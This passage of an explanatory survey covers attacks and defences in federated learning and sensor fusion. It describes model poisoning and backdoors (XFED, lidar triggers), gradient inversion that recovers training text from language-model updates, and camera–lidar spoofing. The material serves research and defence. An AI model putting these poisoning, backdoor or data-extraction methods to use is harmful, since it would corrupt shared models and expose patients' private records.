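Another defence, *norm bounding*, still averages the updates but first shrinks any whose overall size exceeds a fixed limit. With a limit of 2, the 50 becomes 2 and the average is 1.2. The attacker still has some influence, but no more than an honest participant whose update reaches the limit. Norm bounding takes hardly more computing than the plain average, whereas Krum compares every pair of updates. In a round with 5,000 phones, that is about 12.5 million comparisons, each across the whole model.

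### When honest participants differ

All three rules assume that honest updates resemble one another and that false ones stand out. Suppose the fifth participant is instead an honest children's hospital that sends 3.0 because pneumonia looks different in its patients. The median is still 1.0, the trimmed mean is still 1.03 and Krum still picks 1.0. The rules discard the hospital's update just as they discarded the attacker's, and they may do so in every round, leaving a model that works worse for children. If the aggregator loosens the filter to accept 3.0, it also accepts 2.9 from an attacker.

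Shejwalkar and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy by dividing a standard set of small photographs unevenly among 1,000 simulated participants. The plain average and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum 86.2% and the median 84.2%, while Krum reached only 46.9%. Rules that keep most of the updates lose little accuracy, but Krum builds each new model from one participant's update, so it loses the most when no single participant is typical.

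Other filters sort the updates into clusters and keep the largest. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that a method that always makes two clusters will discard honest updates in a round without an attack. Attackers can exploit this rigidity by sending honest updates in some rounds, which earns them a good reputation, and poisoned ones in others. Honest updates may also be widely scattered while the false ones are close together and look like a consensus. Zhang and colleagues propose using at least two participants known to be honest as reference points. A hospital network could probably name two, but the operator of a phone app would find it harder.

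### Attacks that stay within the normal spread

An attacker who expects a filter will send a value less extreme than 50. In the example, sending 0.9 makes the trimmed mean 0.97, compared with the honest participants' average of 1.0. That change is small, but the attacker can make similar changes to every weight in every round, always in the harmful direction, while honest participants' errors partly cancel out.

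To do this, the attacker has to know how much honest updates normally vary. In most earlier attacks, the dishonest participants pooled their own honest updates to estimate the spread and then agreed on what to send. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) removes the need for this coordination, which is difficult to keep up across thousands of hijacked devices and may expose the attackers. Each attacker works alone, without knowing which defence the aggregator uses. It computes an honest update and pushes it the wrong way by a plausible amount. It estimates that amount from how far the shared model, which every participant receives, has moved in past rounds.

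Mouri and colleagues tested this on six datasets, including images, purchases and motion data from smartphones, usually with 20% of the participants hostile. The table shows their results for handwritten digits, with accuracy averaged over the last tenth of training. The right-hand column gives results for an older attack in which the hostile participants cooperate and know the aggregator's rule.

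| Aggregation rule | Accuracy without attack | Points lost to XFED | Points lost to the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 85.2 |
| Median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 | Not tested |
| FLTrust | 95.5% | 7.4 | Not tested |

The older rules therefore greatly reduced the damage but did not prevent it, while SignGuard, a filter from 2022, did no better than the plain average. XFED broke SignGuard and four other recent defences with 5% of participants hostile. On this dataset, the older attack did more harm than XFED against the median and the trimmed mean, although Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats existing attacks in almost all cases. XFED stands out mainly because the attackers need to know so little.

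FLTrust held up best. Its aggregator keeps its own small, clean dataset, computes a reference update from it and gives less weight to updates that point in a different direction. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning was meant to keep participants' data off the server. The clean data also has to be representative. When they skewed its mix of classes on the purchase dataset, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9%.

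### How many participants can an attacker control?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that we can learn little about real systems from such experiments, because they assume far too many attackers. Earlier research commonly let the attacker control 20% to 50% of participants. Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million hijacked phones. The researchers consider 0.1% a realistic maximum for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and, for the keyboard app, would still mean hijacking 100,000 phones.

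Random selection protects such large systems further. If 0.01% of phones are hostile and the server picks 50 per round, a hostile one takes part in only about one round in 200. On the photographs, model poisoning at that rate lowered the accuracy of a model trained with plain averaging from 86.6% to 82.9%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. That seems too strong, because accuracy on purchase data fell from 85.4% to 76.4%. Their case for simple defences is stronger, since with norm bounding, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in most settings even when 1% of participants were hostile.

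These ceilings came from earlier surveys and discussions with experts rather than counts of real attacks, and an attacker might get around them by registering fake participants instead of hijacking real ones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) priced a fake participant at $1 and a hijacked one at $100. Against 3,400 honest participants and norm bounding, 179 fakes cost $179 and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. An attacker spending $1,458 could make up 30% of the participants and lower accuracy by 17 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the operator keeps fake accounts out, so their reassuring conclusion depends on how well the operator does that.

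Mouri and colleagues reject the conclusion that plain averaging is safe enough. They expect ordinary malware to infect enough devices, since XFED doesn't require those devices to communicate. This makes a large attack easier to run, but they did not measure how many devices malware would capture. When they simulated 50,000 participants, they again assumed that 20%, or 10,000, were hostile. The two papers disagree mainly about how large that share would be.

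Shejwalkar and colleagues also studied only attacks that lower overall accuracy, not backdoors. Chen and colleagues tested six known backdoor attacks in a system where 1 to 10 of the 100 participants were hostile. Participants had different data and computing power, and in each round the server chose ten at random and combined their updates by plain averaging. They calculated that an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 participants to get at least four of the ten places in 99% of rounds, although some earlier papers assumed a fixed number of attackers in every round.

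Under idealised conditions, several of the attacks worked in almost every test. Under realistic conditions, several still succeeded often on images and text, but results on tables of data were inconsistent. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays, one attack remained effective while three others were much weaker. On purchase records, another attack succeeded at one particular share of hostile participants, but the model's ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. These results are good evidence that older studies exaggerated the danger, and that a small minority of participants can sometimes plant a backdoor in an undefended system.

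Random selection and large numbers give the 50 hospitals little protection, because all of them take part in every round and a single dishonest one makes up 2% of the total, 200 times the ceiling for model poisoning on phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely anyway, because hospitals sign contracts and maintain their software professionally, and an intruder would have to keep access throughout training. They may well be right, but simulations cannot test this judgement about people and institutions. If it is wrong and the network uses the plain average, one dishonest hospital is enough to ruin the model. Using the median or norm bounding would contain most of the harm from one hospital, with few drawbacks.

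### Checking the aggregator's work

Shejwalkar and colleagues also remark that anyone able to control a tenth or more of an app's users, such as an insider at the company that makes it, could probably control the server too. An attacker who controls the server doesn't need to get malicious updates past a median. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists direct manipulation of the shared model among the things a malicious server can do. The server could also leave out one hospital's update or count another's twice. The hospitals see only the finished model, and an aggregator that filters updates can cite the filter as its reason for excluding one.

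*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the aggregator must prove that it filtered and averaged the participants' updates correctly. The system uses two cryptographic tools.

A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope: it fixes a number without showing it. To commit to a number v, a hospital picks a random number r and publishes

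c = v·G + r·H

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together. Every possible v has some r that gives the same c, so c reveals nothing about v. But finding a second pair that fits is infeasible, so the hospital cannot change its number later. Commitments also add up. The sum of a commitment to 3 and a commitment to 4 is a commitment to 7, so an outsider can compute a commitment to the total of all updates without opening any of them.

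A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces somebody that a statement about hidden numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The simplest case is proving that you know the v and r behind c:

1. Pick two random numbers a and b, and publish A = a·G + b·H.
2. Hash A and c together to get a challenge e, which nobody can predict before A is fixed.
3. Publish s = a + e·v and t = b + e·r.
4. Anyone can now check that s·G + t·H = A + e·c.

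The random values a and b hide v and r in the published answers. A participant who doesn't know v and r has only a negligible chance of producing answers that pass the check. Longer proofs built from similar steps can show, for example, that one hidden number is the product of two others or that it exceeds a threshold.

In each round, every participant scales its update to a standard length, publishes a commitment to each weight on a public board that nobody can erase, and sends the update itself to the aggregator. The aggregator adds up the scaled updates to get a common direction and measures each update's *cosine similarity* to it, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. It drops updates below a threshold and averages the rest. The timing tests used a threshold of 0.903, or an angle of about 25 degrees. Finally, the aggregator publishes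 proofs that it computed the similarities, applied the threshold and took the average correctly. A checker uses the full list of signed commitments on the board, so verification fails if the aggregator skipped or swapped one. The checker does not learn which participants the filter rejected, or how many.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose this filter because it needs only multiplication, addition and comparison. A median requires sorting, which takes a lot of computation to prove about hidden numbers. They tested the filter on three datasets against six attacks, with 10% to 40% of participants hostile. On average it lost 2.7 points of accuracy compared with an attack-free plain average, against 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The gap between 2.7 and 2.8 is too small to matter, so the aggregator seems to have become checkable without a visible loss of accuracy. Their earlier filter, which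 is impractical to prove, lost 1.8. XFED was not among the six attacks, and none of the six was tuned to get past this filter's threshold. The filter can also reject an honest participant, such as a children's hospital, because its update points in an unusual direction. The proof would still be valid, since it shows only that the filter was applied correctly.

Lesaignoux and colleagues built a small prototype and estimated how long the proofs would take in larger runs. For a model with a million weights and 100 participants, they expect one round to take about two and a half minutes to prove and a minute and a half to check. With 1,000 participants, they expect 30 minutes to prove and 14 to check, so generating the proofs for 30 rounds would take 15 hours. That may be acceptable for hospitals that spent months collecting scans, but language models have far more than a million weights. The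 checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so even the smallest model in the gibberish experiments, with 600 million, would need about 14 hours of checking per round for 100 participants.

The basic version also assumes that the aggregator isn't colluding with a participant, because the aggregator checks that each update has the standard length. An optional extra proof from each participant removes that assumption, but for 1,000 participants it would add about 28 minutes of checking per round. Outsiders learn nothing about individual updates, but the aggregator receives them all unencrypted, and updates can reveal the records used to compute them.

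## What do shared updates reveal, and does hiding them hide the poison too?

In the simplest case, the aggregator can recover a patient's record from a hospital's update with a single division.

### Dividing one gradient by another

Most models contain layers that multiply an input x, such as a patient's measurements, by a table of weights W and add a list of further weights b, called *biases*:

z = Wx + b

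Suppose the error would rise at a rate d if the first entry of z rose. Raising the first bias raises that entry by the same amount, so the bias has a gradient of d. Raising the first weight in the top row of W raises the entry x₁ times as fast, so that weight has a gradient of d · x₁, the next one has d · x₂, and so on. The gradient for the whole row is therefore d times the patient's measurements, and dividing by the bias gradient leaves the measurements themselves:

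x = (gradient for a row of W) ÷ (gradient for the matching entry of b)

If a hospital trains on one patient and sends a gradient of (0.6, −0.2, 1.0) for a row of weights and 0.2 for that row's bias, the aggregator can divide the first by the second to recover the patient's input, x = (3, −1, 5). The aggregator needs only one row whose bias gradient isn't zero.

Hospitals normally average the gradients over several records, called a *batch*. Suppose the batch also contains a patient with the measurements (1, 4, 2) and a bias gradient of 0.6. This patient's row gradient is (0.6, 2.4, 1.2), so the row gradients add up to (1.2, 2.2, 2.2) and the bias gradients to 0.8. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (1.5, 2.75, 2.75), which is a quarter of the first patient's measurements plus three quarters of the second's and matches neither patient.

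An aggregator that tampers with the model can separate the patients' contributions again. Many layers replace negative outputs with zero, and a patient for whom a row outputs zero adds nothing to that row's gradient. The aggregator could set one row to give a positive output only for patients over 60, and another only for those over 70. If both rows feed into the rest of the model in the same way, subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the contribution of patients between 60 and 70. If only one patient is in that range, the division gives that patient's exact record.

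An earlier attack of this kind recovered up to 1,024 photographs from one batch in 10 rounds, but the attacker couldn't tell whether a slice held one record or several. A person can see when a recovered photograph is a jumble, but a mixture of two patients' blood values looks like a third patient. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds an algebraic test that certifies when a slice contains exactly one record, and then recovers that record's label too. The paper assumes that participants run whatever weights they receive without checking them, and that each sends the gradient of a single training step.

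### Guessing a record and checking its gradient

An honest-but-curious aggregator sends out the real model, so it has to search instead. In *gradient matching*, it makes up a record x′, computes the gradient that this record would produce, and compares it with the gradient g that the hospital sent. It then adjusts the made-up record to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the search as

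x̂ = arg min ‖∇ℓ(x′) − g‖²

where x̂ is the made-up record whose gradient comes closest to the real one. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the record changes.

Different records can produce the same gradient. In the one-weight model from the first section, a patient with a measurement of 1 and pneumonia gives a gradient of −0.5, and so does a patient with a measurement of −1 and no pneumonia. Real models have millions of weights, which rules out most wrong guesses. Averaging over a batch brings back some of the ambiguity, because many combinations of records have nearly the same average gradient.

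Text is harder to recover this way, since one word cannot gradually turn into another. Recent attacks narrow down the possible words first. A language model turns each token into an embedding, and each column of a layer's gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If a batch has two tokens, with embeddings (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1), every column has the form (p, q, 2p + q) for some numbers p and q. A token with the embedding (1, 1, 1) doesn't fit that form, so the attacker can rule it out.

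With three unrelated tokens, any list of three numbers would pass the test. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, so the test keeps working until the batch contains about that many tokens. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) describe this limit of their attack in *TIGER*.

### How much text the attacks of 2026 recovered

These attacks share most of their assumptions. The attacker is an honest-but-curious aggregator that knows the model and sees one participant's update by itself. The studies measure success with *ROUGE-1*, a score from 0 to 100 for how many words or tokens match the original, in any order.

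Earlier attacks gave each token a yes-or-no test, whose result small numerical errors can change. Kalikman and colleagues instead measure how far a guess is from fitting and reduce that distance step by step. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, assemble candidate sentences, compute the gradient each would produce, and pick the few whose gradients together best explain the observed one. Meerza, Wang and Liu (2026), in *FEDSPY-LLM*, recover a set of tokens, then work out their order. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, attack *adapters*, small extra layers that participants train while the main model stays fixed.

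| Study | Model | Text | Batch size | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 16-token passages | 1 | 98.8 |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3, 4 billion parameters | 16-token passages | 8 | 92.2 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 1 | 99.5 |
| Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 8 | 88.4 |
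| Meerza and colleagues | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Short sentences | 4 | 96.6 |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | Clinical notes | 16 | 77.0 |
| Meerza and colleagues | GPT-2 | Clinical notes | 128 | 20.2 |
| Chen, Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5 with adapters, 7 billion parameters | Single sentences | 128 | 100 |

A score well below 100 can still mean a serious leak. Meerza and colleagues rebuilt one note, about a newborn, from a batch of four clinical notes. The rebuilt text gave the baby's sex, the intensive care unit, a garbled version of the suspected diagnosis and the baby's name with one letter missing. A score of 20, though, may reflect little more than words that appear in most notes.

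Adapters were supposed to leak less because participants send far fewer numbers. Meerza and colleagues found this partly true. Their score for Llama-2 fell from 96.6 to 55.7 with one lightweight training method and to 41.1 with another. Chen, Luo and colleagues got a perfect score, but they assume that the adapter sits directly after the layer that turns tokens into embeddings. This adapter begins with a layer of the form z = Wx + b, so dividing its gradients gives mixtures of the embeddings. They say their attack would not directly apply to other lightweight methods.

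Their attack is also limited to recovering as many different tokens as the adapter's first layer has rows, which was 640 for GPT-2 Large. In one collection, the sentences average 19 words, so 32 of them contain about 610 words and 64 contain about 1,220. The attack recovered batches of 32 almost perfectly and nothing from batches of 64. These results fit the limit well, although repeated words make the comparison inexact.

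Several other obstacles were weak. A hospital often makes several training passes over its data before it sends an update, which blurs the link between the update and any one record. Li and Li still scored 95.3 on GPT-2 after ten passes. Storing the gradients at half the usual precision lowered Kalikman and colleagues' score only from 99.1 to 94.5. Chen, Luo and colleagues still recovered about 65% of the text after deleting the smallest 90% of gradient entries. Larger models may leak more. At a batch size of 64, Meerza and colleagues scored 52.3 on a model with 8 billion parameters and 69.1 on one with 70 billion.

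Text is hardest to recover from shared updates when large batches of long documents are combined with random noise. When Kalikman and colleagues added noise with a typical size of 0.001 to every gradient entry, their attack's score fell to 71.1 for one passage and 19.4 for eight. *Encoder* models, which read a whole text at once instead of word by word, resisted the attack even better. With these models, noise of only 0.00001 cut the score for a single passage from 90.8 to 48.1.

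### Adding up updates that nobody can read

All four attacks need one participant's update by itself. In *secure aggregation*, the participants disguise their updates so that the aggregator learns only the sum.

Suppose three hospitals want to send 5, 7 and 4. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, called a *mask*: 3 for the first and second hospitals, 8 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask and the other subtracts it:

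- first hospital: 5 + 3 + 8 = 16
- second hospital: 7 − 3 + 2 = 6
- third hospital: 4 − 8 − 2 = −6

The aggregator receives 16, 6 and −6. They sum to 16, just as 5, 7 and 4 do, because the masks cancel. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range and let the sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value could stand for any true value.

If a hospital's connection fails partway through, its masks no longer cancel. The hospitals therefore give each other pieces of their secrets beforehand, so that if enough hospitals combine their pieces, they can rebuild the missing masks. In a network of thousands of phones, sharing masks with every other participant would also be too much work. *Armadillo* (2025) outlines a protocol in which each participant shares masks with only a small group of neighbours, and the size of that group grows with the logarithm of the number of participants.

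The sum still contains information. If 49 of the 50 hospitals work with the aggregator, they can subtract their own updates and read the last one. If they don't, and each hospital trains on eight records, the sum is in effect the gradient of a batch of 400. That is three times the largest batch in the table, so the individual records should be much harder to separate, but Kalikman and colleagues list secure aggregation among the defences they have not tested. The batch size is also less reassuring against an aggregator that tampers with the model, since such an attack has already separated 1,024 photographs.

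### The masks hide a false update as well

Suppose the third hospital enters 400 instead of 4. It sends 400 − 8 − 2 = 390, which with realistic masks would look as random as −6 did. The aggregator can compute only the total, 412. That may look too large, but the aggregator cannot tell which hospital caused it or remove the 400. An attacker who enters 12 instead of 4 may not raise suspicion.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum cannot help here because they need access to individual updates. Martínez-Luaña, Gude-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing*, note that such rules usually assume access to raw or lightly processed updates, which exposes participants to the attacks above. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes the opposite problem,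 that secure aggregation protects only confidentiality and lets hostile updates through.

Norm bounding can still work on hidden updates if each participant proves that its update is within a set limit. Using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, a hospital can show that its number lies between −10 and 10 without revealing it. The third hospital cannot produce that proof for 400, but it can still cheat within the limit by entering 10 or −10, which changes the total from 16 to 22 or 2.

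The proofs are small. *ZK-HybridFL* (2026) gives about 8.1 kilobytes for a proof that an update's overall size is below a limit, while an update with a million weights takes up about four megabytes. Producing the proofs is more work. In an earlier scheme that *Armadillo* uses for comparison, each participant commits to every entry of its update and its mask, then proves that the update is small enough and that it added the mask correctly. For a million weights, it must commit to two million numbers in every round. A participant might also try to get around the limit by submitting several updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues suggest a type of signature that exposes repeat submissions without naming the signer.

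A poisoned update can still have a valid proof. A technician's mislabelled X-rays lead to an update of ordinary size, and the XFED attackers deliberately keep their updates within the normal range. Proofs of quality have a similar weakness. In the basic design of *ZK-HybridFL*, each participant proves its model's accuracy on test data it chooses privately, so a dishonest participant can choose easy cases and truthfully prove high accuracy.

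A more ambitious approach runs the filter itself on hidden values. In *secret sharing*, a hospital splits 7 into random pieces, such as 12, −9 and 4, and gives each to a different participant. No single piece reveals anything, but the participants can add two hidden numbers by adding their pieces. Multiplication is harder and uses up a set of random numbers prepared in advance. *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025) uses this method to compute the size of each hidden update. The aggregator learns only the size and excludes anyone whose update falls outside the permitted range. The participants then compute the filtered result, also using their pieces.

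Finding an update's size means squaring every entry, so a million weights take about a million multiplications on hidden values. A median would take even more computation, as it does with proofs. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues consider such cryptographic methods too computationally demanding for many real systems. They propose mixing the data with random noise so that the aggregator can recover an approximate answer with less computation.

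For the 50 hospitals, proofs of bounded updates look like the better choice. They would prevent one dishonest hospital from ruining the model with a single huge update, and the aggregator could not read anyone's records. However, small, persistent manipulation may go unnoticed.

### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates, but the sum and the finished model can still give patients away. *Differential privacy* limits how much either can depend on any one record. A randomised computation M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set of outcomes S,

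P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails. Suppose ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. An outcome that has a 1% chance without a patient's record then has at most a 2.7% chance with it, so someone who sees that outcome learns little about whether the patient was in the data.

The usual way to train a model under this limit changes ordinary training as follows:

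1. Compute the gradient of each record separately.
2. *Clip* it to a maximum length C, as norm bounding does with whole updates. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise with a typical size of σ · C to each entry.
4. Divide by the number of records and adjust the weights.

Clipping limits how far one record can move the sum, and the noise hides a movement of that size. The noise distorts the average less when batches are larger. With σ and C both 1, the noise in the average is 0.01 per weight for 100 records and 0.0001 for 10,000. The final ε depends on σ, the share of the data in each batch and the number of training steps.

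Who adds the noise also matters. Chen, Luo and colleagues had the server add it, but the server was the attacker in their scenario and would have seen the gradients before adding noise. With secure aggregation, the hospitals can each add a share of the noise, so the aggregator never sees an update without it. Independent noise partly cancels, so if each of the 50 hospitals adds noise of size 0.14, the total is about 1 (0.14 × √50).

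### What the noise costs

Recent attack studies disagree about how much noise a model can tolerate. Chen, Luo and colleagues clipped updates at 1 and found that noise of σ = 0.01 did nothing to stop their attack. At σ = 2, they recovered less than 2% of the text, but report that noise strong enough to stop the attack made the model unusable. Meerza and colleagues went no higher than σ = 0.00001 when they trained BERT, an older language model, on film reviews, because its accuracy dropped substantially. Their attack still scored 59.1 on batches of four when they combined noise with clipping.

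Kalikman and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained Gemma-3 to answer multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, and it fell close to chance only at 1. Their attack still scored 71.1 on single passages with noise of 0.001, but they didn't test the attack at 0.01. Noise between those two levels might protect the text with little loss of accuracy.

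These figures differ a thousandfold partly because the models, tasks and gradient sizes differ, so a safe amount of noise for one system is a poor guide for another. They are also amounts of noise, not values of ε, so a hospital that wants a formal guarantee has to calculate ε for its own clipping, batches and number of steps, and then measure the accuracy it loses.

Theory suggests that more training won't remove the loss. For an idealised error surface shaped like a bowl, Ren and Zhang prove that private training ends up with an error above the best possible by at most

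η · l · a² · σ² / (2c)

where η is the step size, a is the clipping limit, and l and c describe how steeply the bowl curves. Doubling the noise quadruples this bound. Longer training doesn't lower it, because the true gradient shrinks near the bottom of the bowl while the noise stays the same size. Smaller steps do, but they slow the training down. Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only at right angles to the gradient, which keeps the model moving in the right direction. Their security argument covers reconstruction of the input, though, which is a narrower promise than differential privacy.

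### Why the limit holds for a few poisoned records but not for hundreds

Differential privacy also limits the effect of a poisoned record, because the definition applies whatever the differing record contains. Let S be the set of models that contain a certain backdoor. Suppose training on clean data produces such a model with a probability of 0.1%, and ε is 1. One poisoned record can then raise this probability to at most 0.27%.

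For several poisoned records, the same step applies once per record, so the limit grows by a factor of e^ε each time. For k records, the factor is e^(kε):

| Poisoned records | Factor for ε = 1 | Highest possible chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 7 | 1,097 | No limit (above 100%) |
| 250 | About 10^108 | No limit |

The allowance δ also grows, which makes the real limit slightly weaker. To keep the chance near 1% against 250 poisoned records, ε would have to be about 0.01, because e^2.5 is roughly 12, and that takes something like a hundred times as much noise. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues say that differential privacy does not inherently address manipulation, which is a fair summary for attacks that use more than a handful of records. Even when the limit is empty, the attack may fail because clipping and noise can weaken a backdoor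 in practice, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on clipping the gradients, and a dishonest hospital that runs its own training can skip that step. To limit a whole hospital's influence, the network has to clip each hospital's complete update and add enough noise to hide whether any one hospital took part. A proof that each update is within the size limit can enforce the clipping even under secure aggregation. One dishonest hospital then counts as a single record in the table, whatever it does to its 20,000 patients' data. The noise is a bigger problem for a small network. With the same clipping limit and σ, the noise in an average over 50 hospitals is a hundred times as large as in an average over 5,000 phones.

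## What goes wrong when features from several sources are combined?

*Feature fusion* combines different kinds of data about the same thing, such as one patient's X-ray, blood results and doctor's note, or a camera picture and a radar scan of the same street. The 50 hospitals, by contrast, held the same kind of record about different patients. Engineers use fusion partly because a second source can correct a mistake in the first. Whether it can also correct data that someone has deliberately falsified depends on where the system combines the sources and how much weight it gives each one.

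In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish three designs. *Early fusion* joins raw measurements or simple features before the model analyses them. In *intermediate fusion*, a separate network for each source turns its measurements into an embedding, and the model then merges the embeddings. In *late fusion*, a separate model analyses each source, and a final step combines their conclusions.

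### How the weights decide

Suppose a car looks for pedestrians with a camera and a *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In late fusion, each detector might give a score from 0 to 1, and the car brakes if the weighted average exceeds 0.5:

fused score = w · camera score + (1 − w) · lidar score

A pedestrian is in the road and the lidar score is 0.9, but an attacker has pushed the camera score down to 0. If the camera's weight w is 0.4, the fused score is 0.54 and the car brakes, but if w is 0.5, the fused score is 0.45 and the car drives on. Because scores range from 0 to 1, a false camera score can lower the fused score by at most w.

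Intermediate fusion has no such built-in limit, because the numbers in an embedding can be large. If the camera normally contributes values between −1 and 1 but the attack produces −5, the fused value is 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.28, even though the camera's weight is only 0.2. A small weight protects the car only if the system also limits the size of the values.

Many systems adjust the weights during operation, giving more weight to the less uncertain source. A standard rule weights each measurement by 1/σ², where σ is its uncertainty. If lidar gives a car's position to within 0.1 metres and GPS gives it to within 1 metre, the weights are 100 to 1, and a false GPS signal that is 10 metres off moves the estimate by only 10 centimetres. On a road with few landmarks, the lidar's uncertainty might grow to 2 metres. The weights are then 0.25 to 1, and the same false signal moves the estimate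 by 8 metres. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack of this kind, in which false GPS signals took over the fused position when the lidar and motion sensors were both uncertain.

### Attacking one sensor

Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar systems on recorded drives. They blurred the camera images, as an attacker can by directing sound at the camera's stabiliser. Strong vertical blur lowered one detector's *mean average precision* (an accuracy score between 0 and 1) from 0.473 to 0.354. Even the mildest vertical blur more than tripled the average error of a system that estimates distances.

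Attacks on the radar did much less damage. In a separate test, the same detector's score fell from 0.575 to 0.559 when Zhou and colleagues deleted 70% of the radar points, and to 0.537 when they added half as many false points as there were real ones. These detectors first find objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match one. This removes many false points, but the radar can then do little to help detect a pedestrian the camera has missed.

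In models that combine camera and lidar data, the lidar usually matters more. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) nevertheless defeated six such models by using printed patches to attack only the camera. A patch attached to an object lowered that object's detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. A patch on the road hid nearby objects from two of the models, and the mean average precision of the worse affected model fell from 0.824 to 0.353. The road patch hardly affected the other four because they respond mainly to the parts of an image that contain objects. Cheng and colleagues used each model's internals to design the patches, and *Agent-OBJ* (2026) criticises many fusion attacks for assuming such access.

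Lidar is vulnerable too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites a 2022 attack that used false laser signals to defeat all eight detectors tested, including some that also used a camera. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so false lidar points along the line of sight to a real car can match the camera image.

An attacker can also poison one sensor's training data. In *MOBA*, Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) added a trigger to a small part of a lidar training set and changed the matching labels, so that the trained detector would miss or misjudge a vehicle carrying the physical trigger. The attack success rate was 93.5%, and the backdoor also worked in models that combined lidar with a camera.

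These results come from a fairly small literature. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found that only a few dealt with fusion.

### Checking the sensors against each other

A car can compare its sensors' readings and raise an alarm when they differ. But readings often differ without an attack, because fog scatters laser light and cameras capture little in the dark. In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested an existing check that compares a car's own camera images with lidar data from other cars. It caught about 80% of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 26%, because both kinds of detector make mistakes about distant objects.

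An alarm also doesn't show which sensor is wrong. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) found that when 90% of the lidar data was blocked, a detector that also had a clear camera picture consistently did better than one using the lidar alone. So when the two disagree in bad weather, the car should often follow the camera, but this is the wrong choice if someone has stuck a patch on the car ahead to fool the camera.

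Checking one sensor against another fails if the attacker makes both show the same false object. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted a false car or pedestrian at the same position in the camera image and the lidar data. The detector accepted it in 342 of 400 scenes (85.5%). Khan and Hasan edited recorded data and did not build a physical device. Such a device would have to hit both sensors from the roadside within a fraction of a second. The 85.5% is for both sensors attacked together, so it doesn't show how much the false image contributed.

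An attacker can sometimes disrupt fusion by changing only the timestamps of the measurements. A fusion system pairs each picture with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) changed the timestamps so that the system paired a current picture with an old scan. At ten scans a second, a delay of one scan puts a car approaching at 30 metres per second 3 metres out of place. That delay lowered the precision of car detection by up to 88.5%, and delaying the camera by three frames lowered a measure of tracking accuracy by 73%. Every picture and scan was genuine, so checks for implausible objects could miss the attack.

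### Cars that share what they see

Cars can also send each other sensor data, which helps them see around corners but lets a hostile car join the fusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested what one attacker among three to five simulated cars could do under each design:

| What the cars share | Attacker adds a false object | Attacker hides a real object |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points (early fusion) | 86.0% | 87.3% |
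| Features (intermediate fusion) | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Detected objects (late fusion) | 98.7% | 0.3% |

Late fusion pools the cars' lists of objects. One dishonest car can easily add an object, but it can't delete one that an honest car has listed.

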